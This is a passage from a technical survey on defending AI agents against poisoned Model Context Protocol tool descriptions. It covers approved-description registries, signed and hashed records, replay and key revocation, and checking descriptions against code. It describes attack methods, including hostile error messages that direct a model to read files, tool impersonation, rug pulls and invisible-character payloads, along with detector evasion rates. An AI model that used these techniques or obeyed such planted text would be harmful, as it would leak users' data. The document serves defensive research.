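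Some notes can become part of the schema. *SilentProbe* compared published schemas with versions in which the researchers turned a list of accepted values into an enumerated type. If `note` accepted only "draft" or "final", for example, the registry could list both values in the schema. Software could then reject any other value without a sentence explaining the restriction to the model.

#### Server-wide instructions

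MCP also lets a server supply general instructions that do not belong to any tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) defines them as optional natural-language guidance for LLMs on how to use the server. Model Context Protocol (2025), a blog post, described them as information that the model should always read and noted that a host may put them in the system prompt. These instructions are at least as good a place for an attacker to hide commands as a tool description.

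A host can ignore the server's instructions. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, they arrive only in reply to a discovery request that clients can skip, as modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice* points out. If a server needs to provide general guidance, such as the order in which to call its tools, the registry can store an approved version.

#### Errors and requests for input

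After a call, the server can send text in an error message. MCP recommends that hosts pass these messages to the model when a tool fails, so that the model can correct its mistake. The specification gives the example of a message that a departure date must be in the future. A hostile server could make its tool fail on purpose and return an error message telling the model that it must read a certain file before trying again.

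To prevent this, the registry could store a numbered list of possible errors and their explanations. The server would send only the number, and the host would look up the explanation. MCP already gives numeric codes to malformed requests and unknown tools, but when a tool fails while running, the server returns the reason as ordinary text. With a fixed list, the model would lose any details the list didn't cover.

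The server can also answer a call with a request for more input, such as a form that asks for the user's GitHub name. The user reads this text, so the danger is phishing. The host should make clear that the request comes from the server, and an auditor could approve in advance which fields a tool may ask for.

### Why nobody can write the results in advance

A registry can supply a tool's description but not its results, because a result depends on the arguments and on the state of the world at the time of the call. For example, an auditor can describe a weather tool months in advance, but the forecast has to come from the tool itself.

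The auditor can specify the form of the result in advance. An MCP tool may have an output schema, and servers that provide one must return data that fits it. The specification's example is a weather tool that returns the temperature, the humidity and a description of the conditions. The temperature and humidity are numbers, so they cannot hold a command. The description is free text, but the registry could restrict it to a list of values such as "sunny" and "rain". For `upload_file`, the host could require a link that starts with the storage service's address and ends in a short random code.

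Two practical problems remain. Only 234 of the 1,856 tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* had an output schema, so for most tools the auditor would have to write one and the publisher might have to change the code. MCP also recommends that servers repeat structured data as plain text for older clients. If a host checks the structured data but passes the text copy to the model, the check doesn't protect the model.

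No schema can help with tools meant to fetch prose, such as emails or web pages. These tools have to return what other people wrote, and a length limit or a ban on links would make them less useful without removing the risk. Attacks through tool output matter about as much as the attacks through descriptions that the registry blocks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, "confused deputy" attacks, which reach the model outside the description, succeeded in 25.7% of scored combinations, nearly as often as poisoned descriptions.

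### Who should write the text?

The registry's text needs an author, and each of the three candidates has a different weakness.

| Author | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, with outside approval | Knows the tool best and has already written a text | Wants the tool chosen |
| Operator | Knows the users, the data and the risks of the deployment | Has to write and update a text for every tool |
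| Independent registry | Has no stake in the choice and can serve many operators | Knows neither the code nor the deployment at first hand |

Having the publisher write the description and an outside auditor approve it takes the least work. This should be effective against explicit poisoning, because an auditor will notice a command to read a private key. Promotional descriptions are harder to audit, because they are written to persuade and the auditor has to notice both what is exaggerated and what is missing. An auditor could well approve the statement that `upload_file` returns a download link without asking who can open the link. Fixed rules, such as a ban on superlatives and on comparisons with other tools, would help with exaggeration but not with omissions.

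The operator suffers if an agent misuses a tool, so it has good reason to describe the tool accurately. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, designed a registry of this kind for companies, in which an administrator registers each tool after a security review or a check by two people. In one example, a disgruntled employee edits the description of an internal tool that collects sales data. The new text makes it seem normal to send a copy of the data to an outside backup service, which the employee controls. Narajala and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a central, verified source for descriptions.

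This arrangement suits a company with a security team and a few dozen tools. It makes much less sense on a personal laptop, because few users will write descriptions for forty tools.

An independent registry can spread the work over thousands of operators and describe competing tools in the same style. Its independence depends on who pays for it, since a registry funded by publishers' fees has a reason to describe their tools favorably. It also needs a way to learn what a tool does. Software can generate a description from the tool's code, as Ye and colleagues do, but a remote server's code is usually unavailable.

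The independent registry seems the best author of descriptions for widely used public tools, while the operator is the natural author for in-house tools. The registry can also supply a neutral description and the operator can add a local rule, such as "Do not upload customer files".

### Cartograph: operator-written cards

The built system closest to this design is *Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, September 2026), a proxy between an agent and 22 MCP servers with 374 tools. The agent sees only three tools: `discover` finds suitable tools for a task, `status` gives an overview of the catalogue, and `call` forwards a request to the right server.

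For each server, the proxy keeps a capability card, which Agyemang and colleagues define as C = (I, K, t, P, σ):

- I is the server's identity: its address, connection type and publisher.
- K is a summary of the whole server, with advice on its use and subject tags.
- t is a list of descriptions, one for each tool.
- P records the origin of the text: the program version that generated it, the time and a hash of the schema.
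- σ is a digital signature over everything else on the card.

The operator's own language model writes K and t. The model may use the publisher's description as a hint but must not copy it word for word. The operator then signs the card.

`discover` searches only the operator-written summaries. An embedding model φ turns each tool's summary s(t) into a list of numbers, v = φ(s(t)), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The proxy averages these lists across a server's tools to get a position for the server. When the agent describes its task, the proxy converts the description in the same way, picks the servers closest to it and ranks their tools by similarity.

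This separates declaration from description, much as a registry would. A publisher who adds "always use this tool first" to a description does not change the ranking directly, because the search doesn't use that sentence. The publisher can still influence what the card contains, so Agyemang and colleagues' conclusion that a publisher cannot write text to win the ranking is correct only for the publisher's exact words.

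The weak point in Cartograph is that its card generator uses the server's reply to `tools/list` as a hint, so the model that writes the card may read the same hostile text that the card is meant to keep from the agent. The model can follow a command hidden there, or restate a false claim in other words, which a ban on verbatim copying does not prevent. Cartograph checks new cards for tools whose descriptions are too similar before the cards are used, but it does not check whether the descriptions are true.

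Without the hint, the model would have little more than names and types, and nobody could tell from `file_path` and `note` that a download link is public. An operator who doesn't want to use the publisher's description needs other evidence, such as the tool's code or a trial run.

Besides its own descriptions, Cartograph gives the agent the full schemas and usage examples of the tools that `discover` has ranked. Agyemang and colleagues describe no step that removes the publisher's notes from these schemas. Unless an operator adds one, the first premise of the protection argument fails for the text that the model reads when it fills in a tool's parameters. The operator could easily fix this by having its model write the parameter notes as well.

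The evaluation includes no attack, so it does not show how much protection the cards give. Agyemang and colleagues measured how well `discover` finds the right tool, how much context it saves and how much delay the proxy adds. Their main results also rely on cards produced from a fixed template, with summaries such as "Server: hybrid-scraper. Contains 4 tool(s)." In this set, all 29 tools of one server had the same description. A language model wrote the cards for only seven of the 22 servers, covering 119 tools. Testing the security claim would require planting false or hostile descriptions on a few servers, having the model write the cards, and counting how many of the planted claims appear in the cards.

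The choice of author can affect which servers receive requests. When Agyemang and colleagues mixed cards written by a language model with template cards, the servers with richer summaries drew requests away from the others, though nobody had tried to favour them. Any registry that describes some tools more fully than others will skew selection in the same way, so it needs a uniform style even if all its descriptions are true.

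Agyemang and colleagues say their signature shows which text the operator approved, but not that the tool's code is harmless. Their design also assumes a single operator, so several organisations that wanted to share cards would need a system for distributing and revoking keys.

### Overrides: the same separation for another purpose

Several companies sell proxies or agent platforms that let the operator replace a server's descriptions. They call the replacements "overrides" and advertise them mainly as a way to make tools clearer. MuleSoft, for example, says its *MCP Tool Mapping Policy* is meant to simplify prompts and improve the model's comprehension.

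Stacklok's *Optimizing LLM context with tool filtering and overrides* explains how ToolHive, the company's software for running MCP servers, replaces tool descriptions. The operator writes a new name or description for a tool, and the model sees only the new version. When the model calls the tool, ToolHive restores the original name and forwards the call to the server, which does not change. ToolHive covers the last two steps of the registry design, but it has no auditor and no shared store of approved texts.

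The products differ in how much of the publisher's text they can replace:

- Stacklok's *MCPToolConfig* has fields for the name, description and annotations but none for the notes on parameters. Annotations that the operator does not set come through from the server.
- Google Cloud lets the operator set a name and a description. If there is no override, it can fall back on a stored snapshot of the tool definition.
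- Boomi offers a choice between rewriting a description and appending to it. Appending leaves the publisher's text in place, so it gives no protection against injection.
- Glama (2025) lists the name, description and input schema as things an operator may want to change without maintaining a separate copy of the server.
- slop-mcp, a small open-source proxy, can replace both the description and the documentation of parameters.

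An operator could build a fairly strict version of the registry design from the products that also cover parameters, but would have to override every tool, because a tool without an override normally keeps the publisher's text. Stacklok also warns that somebody has to adjust the settings whenever a server's tools change.

A replacement description can mislead the model even when its author means well. In an example from Stacklok's documentation, an operator renames a tool from `exec_raw_sql` to `run_database_query` and gives it the description "Execute read-only SQL queries against the staging database". The override changes only the text, so the tool can still delete tables unless the server's database account lacks write permission, and the new description makes the tool look safe to the model.

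### Designs that leave the publisher's text in place

Other proposals use registries, signatures or approved lists but still let the model read what the server wrote. They address different problems and could work alongside a description registry.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to control which servers and tools an agent may use. The host checks a signed document that states how sensitive the data sent to a server may be, and keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. For example, an agent connected to Gmail could search messages and create drafts, but the host would refuse a call to `delete_everything` even if the server offered it. Metere does not try to control the content that passes over an approved connection, so the descriptions of the permitted tools still come from Google.

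In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a gateway validates each tool definition and issues a signed credential for it. The host keeps the definitions in a fixed snapshot and makes its calls against it. Before the model sees the definitions, the host removes some fields containing the extension's own technical data but leaves the prose in place.

*The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, an Internet-Draft (Serra, 2026), proposes that a website publish a file about its MCP server. The website could sign the file and include a preview of each tool and its description, but clients would have to treat these previews as advisory and the server's own `tools/list` reply as authoritative. A host with a description registry instead uses the server's reply to find out which tools exist and takes their descriptions from the registry.

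## How does the host know it has the approved text for the right tool?

A registry's description protects the model only if it arrives unchanged and belongs to the tool the host will call. An attacker might alter the approved text on its way to the host, attach it to a different tool, or supply an old text that the auditor has since corrected. To prevent this, the host needs a signed record that ties one exact text to one server, one tool and one version.

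MCP does not provide such records. Shen and colleagues point out that servers send their definitions unsigned and that clients do not store hashes of the ones they have approved. The registry and the host therefore have to bind the approved text to the right tool themselves.

### From a definition to a signed record

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a text, and different programs can write the same tool definition as different bytes. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed security layer for MCP, gives the example that the JavaScript runtime Node.js writes the number 1.0 as `1`, while Python writes it as `1.0`. The hashes differ even though the values are the same, so a host that compared them would reject a legitimate tool.

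Canonicalisation solves this by putting every definition into one agreed form before anyone hashes it. Sharif uses a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. Software that follows it sorts the field names, removes spaces and line breaks between elements, and writes each number and special character in one fixed way. A shortened definition of the weather tool looks like this afterwards:

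```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Returns a seven-day forecast for one city.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"city":{"description":"City and country","type":"string"}},"required":["city"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_forecast"}
```

The registry and its hosts have to use the same rules. For example, Metere's format for signed server documents also sorts the members of lists, which Sharif's rules do not. A host that mixed the two could reject a valid definition.

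The registry then places the approved definition in a record and signs it. An invented record for the weather tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "https://weather.example",
  "tool": "get_forecast",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "declarationHash": "(hash of the declaration the auditor examined)",
  "definition": "(the approved definition above)",
  "recordNumber": 7,
  "expires": "2027-01-31"
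}
```

The signature covers every field, so nobody can move the description to another server without making the signature invalid. Each time the host loads the server's tools, it goes through these steps:

1. It confirms which server it has reached.
2. It puts the server's capability declaration into canonical form and computes the hash.
3. It fetches the registry's record and checks the signature with a public key that it already holds.
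4. It compares the server, tool, version and declaration hash in the record with its own findings.
5. It checks that the record has not expired and that the registry has not withdrawn it.
6. It gives the model the definition from the record, or hides the tool if any check has failed.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes the comparison in step 4 easier. According to its changelog, a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, so the host should receive the same declaration that the auditor examined.

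The version number is the weakest part of the comparison because the server reports it. For a local server, the host can compute the software package's hash and compare it with the hash of the audited package. For a remote server, the host has to rely on the publisher's claim that the code behind version 2.1.0 hasn't changed.

The host also has to compute hashes itself. In Sharif's draft, the server sends a hash with each signed definition, and the client compares it with the hash it stored earlier. The draft's verification steps do not include recomputing the hash, which the publisher's signature does not cover. Read literally, the steps would let a publisher sign a new description, attach the old hash, and pass both the signature check and the hash comparison.

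### Which changes a hash reveals

Suppose somebody changes the note on `city` from "City and country" to "City and country, followed by the user's full name". The tool's name and main description stay the same. This could be the work of a publisher, if the host still uses the publisher's text, or of an attacker who has tampered with a stored copy of the registry's text. Whether the host finds out depends on which fields went into the hash:

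| What changes | Hash of the name and main description | Hash of the name, main description and input schema | Hash of the whole definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note on `city` | Same | Different | Different |
| The read-only annotation | Same | Same | Different |
| The tool's code, but no text | Same | Same | Same |

With the narrowest hash, the model could start to send users' names to the weather service while the host reported that nothing had changed.

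Several designs hash only the fields in the middle column. mcpseal, a free command-line tool for detecting rug pulls, records each tool's name, description and input schema. *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* (2026), a design document, hashes only the same three fields, plus a server label where needed. Sharif says the MCPS signature covers the full tool object, but the list of signed fields contains only the name, description, input schema and author's web address.

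All three leave out annotations and the output schema. This omission matters because poisoned annotations worked nearly as often as poisoned descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. A hash of the whole definition would cover both, but even a punctuation fix would then need a new approval. That should be tolerable in a registry, where the auditor decides when the text changes.

### Binding the text to a server

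The record has to identify the server because a model cannot tell from a tool's name, description and schema who runs it. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected five models to a legitimate server and an attacker's server. The user wanted the legitimate server's tool, which fetched and stored datasets. The paper tested twelve versions of the attacker's tool. Its name was either the same as the legitimate tool's or unrelated, its schema either suited the task or didn't, and its description was unrelated, copied from the legitimate tool, or strengthened with claims of authority.

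The attack worked best when the attacker's tool had the same name as the real one, a description that fitted the task and a compatible schema. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 then often picked the attacker's tool. Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user for clarification, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes picked the attacker's tool and sometimes asked. Asking is much safer than guessing, but it also means the model could not tell from the text it had which tool was right. Some attacks worked even without a shared name, when the attacker combined claims of authority with a compatible schema.

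Better descriptions alone would not fix this, and a registry could make it worse. If two servers offer honest tools for the same job, an auditor who writes in a uniform style will describe them in nearly the same words. The host should therefore add the server's verified name to each tool the model sees. It must use that same identity to send the call, which Cursor failed to do when Li and Gao gave it two tools called `send_email`.

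For a remote server, the identity can be its web address, which the host confirms through the same certificates that browsers use. A local server has no web address, so the host can use the hash of its package instead.

The signed record should always contain this identity. In Sharif's draft, the author's web address is optional, and if an author leaves it out, any server can offer the signed tool. Metere's signed documents can list the web hosts that may use them. Metere added a check of this list after adversarial tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version.

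### Trust on first use, or a key known in advance

The simplest way to detect changes needs no registry. Under trust on first use, the host stores the hash of the first definition it receives for a tool and compares every later definition with it. mcpseal does this by starting each server the user has configured, writing the tools' hashes to a lock file, and then running the servers through a proxy that blocks a tool if its description or input schema changes.

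A stored hash doesn't help if the description is already poisoned when the host first connects, because the host stores the hash of the poisoned text and then protects that text from change. First connections are common, since every new laptop or cloud machine starts without stored hashes. mcpseal's documentation advises developers to keep the lock file with the project's shared code, so that colleagues compare against the same hashes. *ADR-004* (2026), from MCP Hangar, a security product for MCP servers, rejects automatic pinning on first sight as a security risk and requires an administrator to approve each new hash.

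With a registry, the host has the registry's public key before it connects to the server. The key can come with the host's software, or the operator can install it. Even the first definition then needs approval from someone other than the server. Metere's system also locks its set of trusted keys at startup, so an attacker cannot add one while the agent is running.

| Attack | Trust on first use | Signature from a registry known in advance |
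|---|---|---|
| Poisoned or shadowing text at first contact | Lets it through | Stops it, unless the auditor approved it |
| Rug pull in the definition | Stops it | Stops it, unless the auditor approves the change |
| Rug pull in the code alone | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| A new server that imitates a trusted one | Lets it through as a new tool | Stops it if the server is unregistered |
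| Replay of an old definition | Stops it if the host has stored a newer one | Lets it through, unless the host also checks that the record is current |

A host can use both methods. If it pins the registry's text as well, it will detect a change made with a stolen registry key, but it will also raise an alert whenever the registry makes a legitimate correction.

### The main proposals and where they stand

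*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposed one of the earlier designs, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The publisher signs each definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature and asks the user to approve every new version. An extended form uses OAuth, a common standard for granting one program access to another. An identity provider, such as a company's login service, issues a token tied to one version of one tool and can later revoke it.

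Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, by which they mean a tool that impersonates a trusted one. A signature stops an impostor, who lacks the real publisher's key, but it doesn't stop a publisher from signing a poisoned description of its own tool. The paper reports no attack tests. It lists several obstacles to adoption, including managing keys and tokens and explaining approval requests to users. Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated ETDI in their own copy of MCP's Python software kit, but ETDI is not part of the protocol.

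SEP-1766 is a simpler proposal that would require every MCP server to publish a hash for each of its tools, which hosts could then pin. Contributors use SEPs, or Specification Enhancement Proposals, to suggest major changes to MCP. The server supplies the hashes without outside approval, so a malicious server could publish a correct hash of a malicious description.

SEP-1766 was still an open proposal on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar, whose developers chose to build it into their product without waiting for a decision. A May copy of the official index, Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, listed 32 final and four accepted proposals, none of which dealt with signing or hashing tool definitions. SEP-1766 was also missing from a June copy. Its absence does not mean that the maintainers rejected it, since under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*,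 a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, and its supporters can revive it by finding one.

In Sharif's more ambitious MCPS, client and server sign every message, and publishers can sign their tool definitions. A trust authority, which any organisation may run, certifies the keys in documents called passports. Of the five trust levels, 0 to 4, only levels 3 and 4 require signed tool definitions. At the lower levels, a host could verify every message and still give the model an unsigned description.

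MCPS is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The August 2026 version expires on 22 February 2027, and its examples still use the March 2025 version of MCP. In May, the IETF's status page for the previous version listed no responsible director and no assigned publication stream, so the IETF had not taken up the draft.

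Metere's *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, from May 2026, is the only one of these proposals from a system in production use. Before the first call, the host fetches the server's signed clearance document and checks who signed it, whether the signer's key has expired, and whether that signer may vouch for the stated level of sensitivity. At every call, it repeats the clearance check and checks the tool against the closed list of permitted tools. Metere had a language model invent 27,025 different tool names to get past the list. Because the host accepts only exact matches, it refused them all, as expected, without sending anything.

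A publisher could rewrite the description of a permitted tool without affecting the clearance, because Metere leaves later changes to a tool's definition to a separate monitoring system. Both editions of Enclawed, the agent software that Metere's company develops, include this system, but the open edition only warns about a failed check. Google publishes no clearance document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed relies on a locally signed file. Metere lists submission to MCP's maintainers as future work, although the paper's acknowledgements mention a companion proposal numbered 2809. That number was not in the May index either.

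None of these designs has an independent auditor sign the description. ETDI and MCPS come closest, and a registry could reuse much of their mechanisms by signing with its own key instead of the publisher's.

### Changing keys and withdrawing approvals

A registry has to replace its signing key from time to time. For a routine change, it can sign the new key with the old one so that hosts can accept it automatically. If the old key has been stolen, this is no longer safe, because the thief could use it to sign a key of their own. Hosts then have to get the new key another way, such as through a software update, and the registry has to sign its genuine records again with the new key.

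In MCPS, a publisher that suspects its key was stolen creates a new one and asks the trust authority for a new passport, which contains a hash of the old key. The authority should then revoke the old passport. The draft recommends a grace period in which hosts accept both passports, so that servers can switch gradually. This makes sense for routine key changes, but after a theft it gives the thief more time to use the stolen key, so the operator should set the period to zero.

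Revocation means withdrawing an approval before it expires. An MCPS trust authority can publish a signed list of revoked passports. Hosts refresh this list every five minutes by default. The host must get the list's address from the authority and never from the server it is checking, because a malicious server could point to a false list. At the strictest level, the host rejects the server if it cannot reach the authority and has no recent answer stored.

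This list is too coarse for a description registry, which should be able to withdraw a single record. The list contains passports, so to withdraw one bad description, an authority would have to revoke the publisher's passport and with it the approval of all that publisher's tools. Metere's design offers even less control over revocation, since a signing key can have an expiry date but a way to revoke keys is still future work.

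### Replaying an old description

An old description can be dangerous even if its signature is valid. Suppose a registry describes a tool as read-only, and the auditor later learns that the tool also deletes files. The auditor corrects the description and signs a new record. An attacker who controls the connection to the registry can still send the host the old record, and so can a forgotten copy of the registry. The old record's signature remains valid because the auditor did sign that text.

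In MCPS, each message contains a random number and the time, and a host rejects a message if it has seen the number before or if the message is older than about five minutes. This replay protection does not stop a server from putting an old tool definition into a new message. The definition has its own signing date, but the publisher's signature does not cover that date, so an attacker could change it. A host that has already stored the newer definition's hash would notice the difference, but a new host would not.

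ETDI includes the version number in the signed definition, so the client can easily recognise an older version. Bhatt and colleagues leave it to policy whether the client allows that version, warns the user or blocks it. Their sample code logs a warning, then accepts the older version and stores it as the approved one. A developer who copied the code without adding a rule would have no protection against replay.

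A registry can also sign a short list of the current record for each tool. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for software releases, where signed metadata names the current release. For example, if the registry issued a new list every day and hosts refused any list more than two days old, an attacker could replay an old description for two days at most. Each host should also remember the highest record number it has seen and reject anything lower. If a publisher has good reason to return to an earlier version of a tool, the registry can reissue the old description under a new number. Public logs can add a further check by letting outsiders see what a registry has signed.

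### What people see and what the model reads

An approval is reliable only if the approver saw the full text. Many approval screens shorten long descriptions or leave out the notes on parameters, and a display can omit characters that the model still receives. An auditor could therefore sign a text without seeing all of it, and every later check would confirm it as the approved text.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight ways of placing hostile text in what a server sends, using a real MCP client and servers built with three software libraries. All eight texts reached the point where a host would pass them to the model, and one did not appear on the simulated approval screen. Rashidi did not measure whether a model would follow the hostile text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, commands in invisible characters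 never worked, so the immediate danger may be small. Relying on models to ignore text that no person has approved is still a poor idea.

Part of the remedy is for the registry to restrict the characters it accepts, for example to the letters, digits, punctuation marks and ordinary spaces of the languages in which it publishes. Model Context Protocol's *Specify Format for Tool Names* set a precedent by proposing that names contain at most 64 characters, all from a short list. Descriptions need a longer list, because people write them in many languages.

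The registry and the host should also show people the same text that the model will get, including parameter notes, default values and annotations. Rashidi recommends either showing a visible mark for any character the screen cannot display or rejecting the text. When a definition changes, the host should ask for approval again, and highlighting the difference would help.

The registry should check the characters before an auditor reads and signs the text. If a host cleans up a description after checking its signature, the model receives text that nobody has approved.

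### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows who approved a text and that it is unchanged, but not that it is true. Sharif warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a tool that changes the user's desktop wallpaper wins approval, and weeks later its publisher alters the server code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information. If the publisher doesn't change the signed definition, its hash and signature stay valid. ETDI lets a publisher include a hash of the tool's programming interface, but the publisher can add a hidden search without changing the interface.

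Aun and colleagues built tools of this kind. Their signed tool for reading scanned documents did its advertised job while leaking confidential data. An honest publisher can cause the same harm by signing a tool after an attacker has slipped malicious code into a software component it uses.

A description can also be false from the start because the auditor misunderstood the tool or trusted the publisher's account of it. In that case, the signature only ensures that every host receives the same false description.

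## How can an auditor find out whether a description is true?

Before signing a description, an auditor has to check whether the text contains instructions to the model and whether it matches what the tool does. Reading the text may be enough for the first check, but the second requires evidence about the tool itself, such as its code or a trial run.

A description can easily pass the first check and fail the second. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found these cases among published tools:

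| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Asks the user to approve an order before sending it to an exchange | Sends the order at once |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key to the reply |
| Gives a local weather forecast | Looks up exchange rates |

None of these descriptions contains a command, but someone who chose the PDF tool because they wanted to keep a contract on their own computer would have sent the contract to another company.

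A true description isn't enough for approval either. Song, Dai and Tao (2026) point out in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* that a harmful tool will pass a consistency check if its description openly states the harm.

### Looking for instructions in the text

The first question is hard to answer with automatic filters because honest descriptions also contain instructions. AppSec Santa, an independent security site, used pattern rules to check 433 tools from 33 servers for its *mcp server security audit 2026*. The rules produced 27 hits, but the site judged only six to be genuine concerns. Most of the 27 were ordinary usage instructions or intended features.

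Song and colleagues tried more elaborate detectors on 503 tools. In 377 of them, the description contained an injected command, and the other 126 were harmless. The last row of the table is their own method, which also uses the tool's code:

| Detector | Poisoned tools it missed | Harmless tools it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injected commands | 60.7% | 1.6% |
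| DataSentinel (large), a model trained against an attacker | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| A general language model with a security prompt | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| A filter for improbable strings of words | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Comparison with the code | 3.5% | 12.7% |

The detectors that read only the description either missed most of the attacks or flagged nearly everything. The word filter failed completely because the attackers' commands are in fluent English. A description is much easier to check when the auditor knows what the code does. If a tool only adds two numbers, there is no reason for its description to mention a file of login keys.

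### Comparing the text with the code

Song and colleagues first prompt a language model to summarise what the tool's code and its helper functions do, without relying on the publisher's description. They then prompt the model to compare this summary with the description. If the description contains an action or requirement that the summary does not support, the method classifies the tool as poisoned.

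The best of the five models tested, Qwen3-14B, classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. Flagging every tool would have scored about 75%, because three quarters of the test set was poisoned. Results varied widely between models. Phi-4 flagged 31.0% of the harmless tools, and the older Vicuna-7B missed 98.1% of the poisoned ones. All five are small models that anyone can download, so a registry could probably do better with a current model.

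Song and colleagues' error analysis lists 15 false alarms (the 12.7% in their table would be 16). In 14 of them, the description overstated what the code did. For example, a tool might be described as producing a detailed analysis when its code only filled in a template. These cases were false alarms in a test for injected commands, but they would be useful to an auditor checking whether descriptions are true.

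The attacks in this test were all injected commands, so the 93.8% result is weak evidence of how well the method detects flattering or incomplete descriptions. Comparing text with code should in principle help detect both, though.

In two cases, the injected command stopped the checking model from returning a usable verdict. Song and colleagues counted both as errors. A registry should treat any unusable verdict as a refusal.

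A false-alarm rate of 12.7% is also a bigger problem outside a test set. If a registry received 1,000 tools, ten of them poisoned, a method with Song and colleagues' rates would catch nine or ten of the poisoned tools. It would also flag about 126 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

### How often published descriptions are wrong

Shi and colleagues define a mismatch precisely. They call what the description says the tool is for Φ_claim, and what the code is for Φ_act. Ψ_claim is the set of effects on the outside world that the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set of effects that the code really has. A description is inconsistent with the code if

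Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

The stated function must exactly match what the tool does, so a description that promises too much or too little counts as a mismatch. Effects only have to be disclosed. A description that warns of an effect the tool never has would still pass, so an auditor can be cautious when listing effects.

To apply the definition, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker. It collects the function that runs when a model calls the tool, the helper functions up to three calls away, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, in separate prompts, whether the description is consistent with this code and whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the two explanations and decide.

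The wording of the question strongly affected how many mismatches were found. On 400 real tools that people had labelled, asking only the first question caught 47.2% of the mismatches, so a registry that simply asks a model "Is this description accurate?" would miss about half of them. Asking only the second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. Combining the two caught 97.5%, and 96.0% of the alarms were correct.

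Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common problem, at 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description of something the code could not do. Undisclosed effects, such as storing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8%.

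The true number of mismatches is probably higher. DCIChecker had passed half of the 400 labelled tools and flagged the other half, but in the full collection it passed far more than it flagged. Five of the 200 labelled tools it passed had mismatches. If that share holds for all the tools it passed, DCIChecker missed nearly 400 mismatches and found about 83% of the total, not 97.5%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases.

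Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had already studied the same problem on 10,240 servers, mainly by looking for behaviour that descriptions leave out. Shi and colleagues rebuilt this method and found that it caught 90 of the 197 confirmed mismatches among the labelled tools. Agent Scan caught 50 and Semgrep caught five, but these are general security scanners that were not designed to check descriptions. The comparison is also biased towards DCIChecker, which had itself picked out 192 of the 197 mismatches.

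Most of these errors seem to come from neglect, as when developers change the code without updating the description, or describe a feature they planned but never added. The errors also cluster, with 8.27% of the servers accounting for 60.3% of the mismatches. An auditor who finds one false description should therefore check the server's other tools more carefully.

### TRUSTDESC: writing the description from the code

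An auditor can skip checking the publisher's description and write a replacement from the code. TRUSTDESC, which Ye and colleagues presented in April 2026, automates this in three stages.

#### Cutting down the code

A server's tools often share one body of code, and a model given all of it may attribute one tool's abilities to another. TRUSTDESC first finds the function where the tool starts, then follows every call from there to other functions in the same code. It notes calls to outside libraries but does not examine the libraries' code.

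The result still contains code that the tool never uses. So a language model goes through the functions one at a time, looks at how the tool calls each one, and removes the branches that no call can reach.

One tool in the study, `create_chart`, draws charts in a spreadsheet. Its underlying function accepts an optional setting for the chart's style, but the tool never supplies it. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly described the style as customisable by users when given the full function. After TRUSTDESC removed the function's unused branches, a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, described the tool correctly.

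#### Writing without the publisher's words

A publisher who knows a model will read the code can put advertising there instead. TRUSTDESC therefore deletes all comments, including the notes programmers write at the top of functions. It cuts the names of functions and variables to 20 characters, and a second model removes promotional words such as "best" from what remains. A language model then writes a summary, a list of what the tool can do, and a description of each input.

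#### Testing each claim

The model may still misread the code, so TRUSTDESC splits the draft into separate statements and tests them. For each statement, a model invents a task, an agent carries it out with the real tool, and another model reads the log and judges whether the statement was correct. TRUSTDESC then removes or corrects the statements judged false.

The tool `apply_formula`, which writes a formula into a spreadsheet cell, shows why this helps. Its code rejects any formula that does not begin with an equals sign, but the function that checks for the sign is two calls away from the start. The first draft described the tool as adding a missing equals sign automatically. TRUSTDESC then had an agent write a formula without the sign, and the tool returned an error. The final description tells the model to include the sign.

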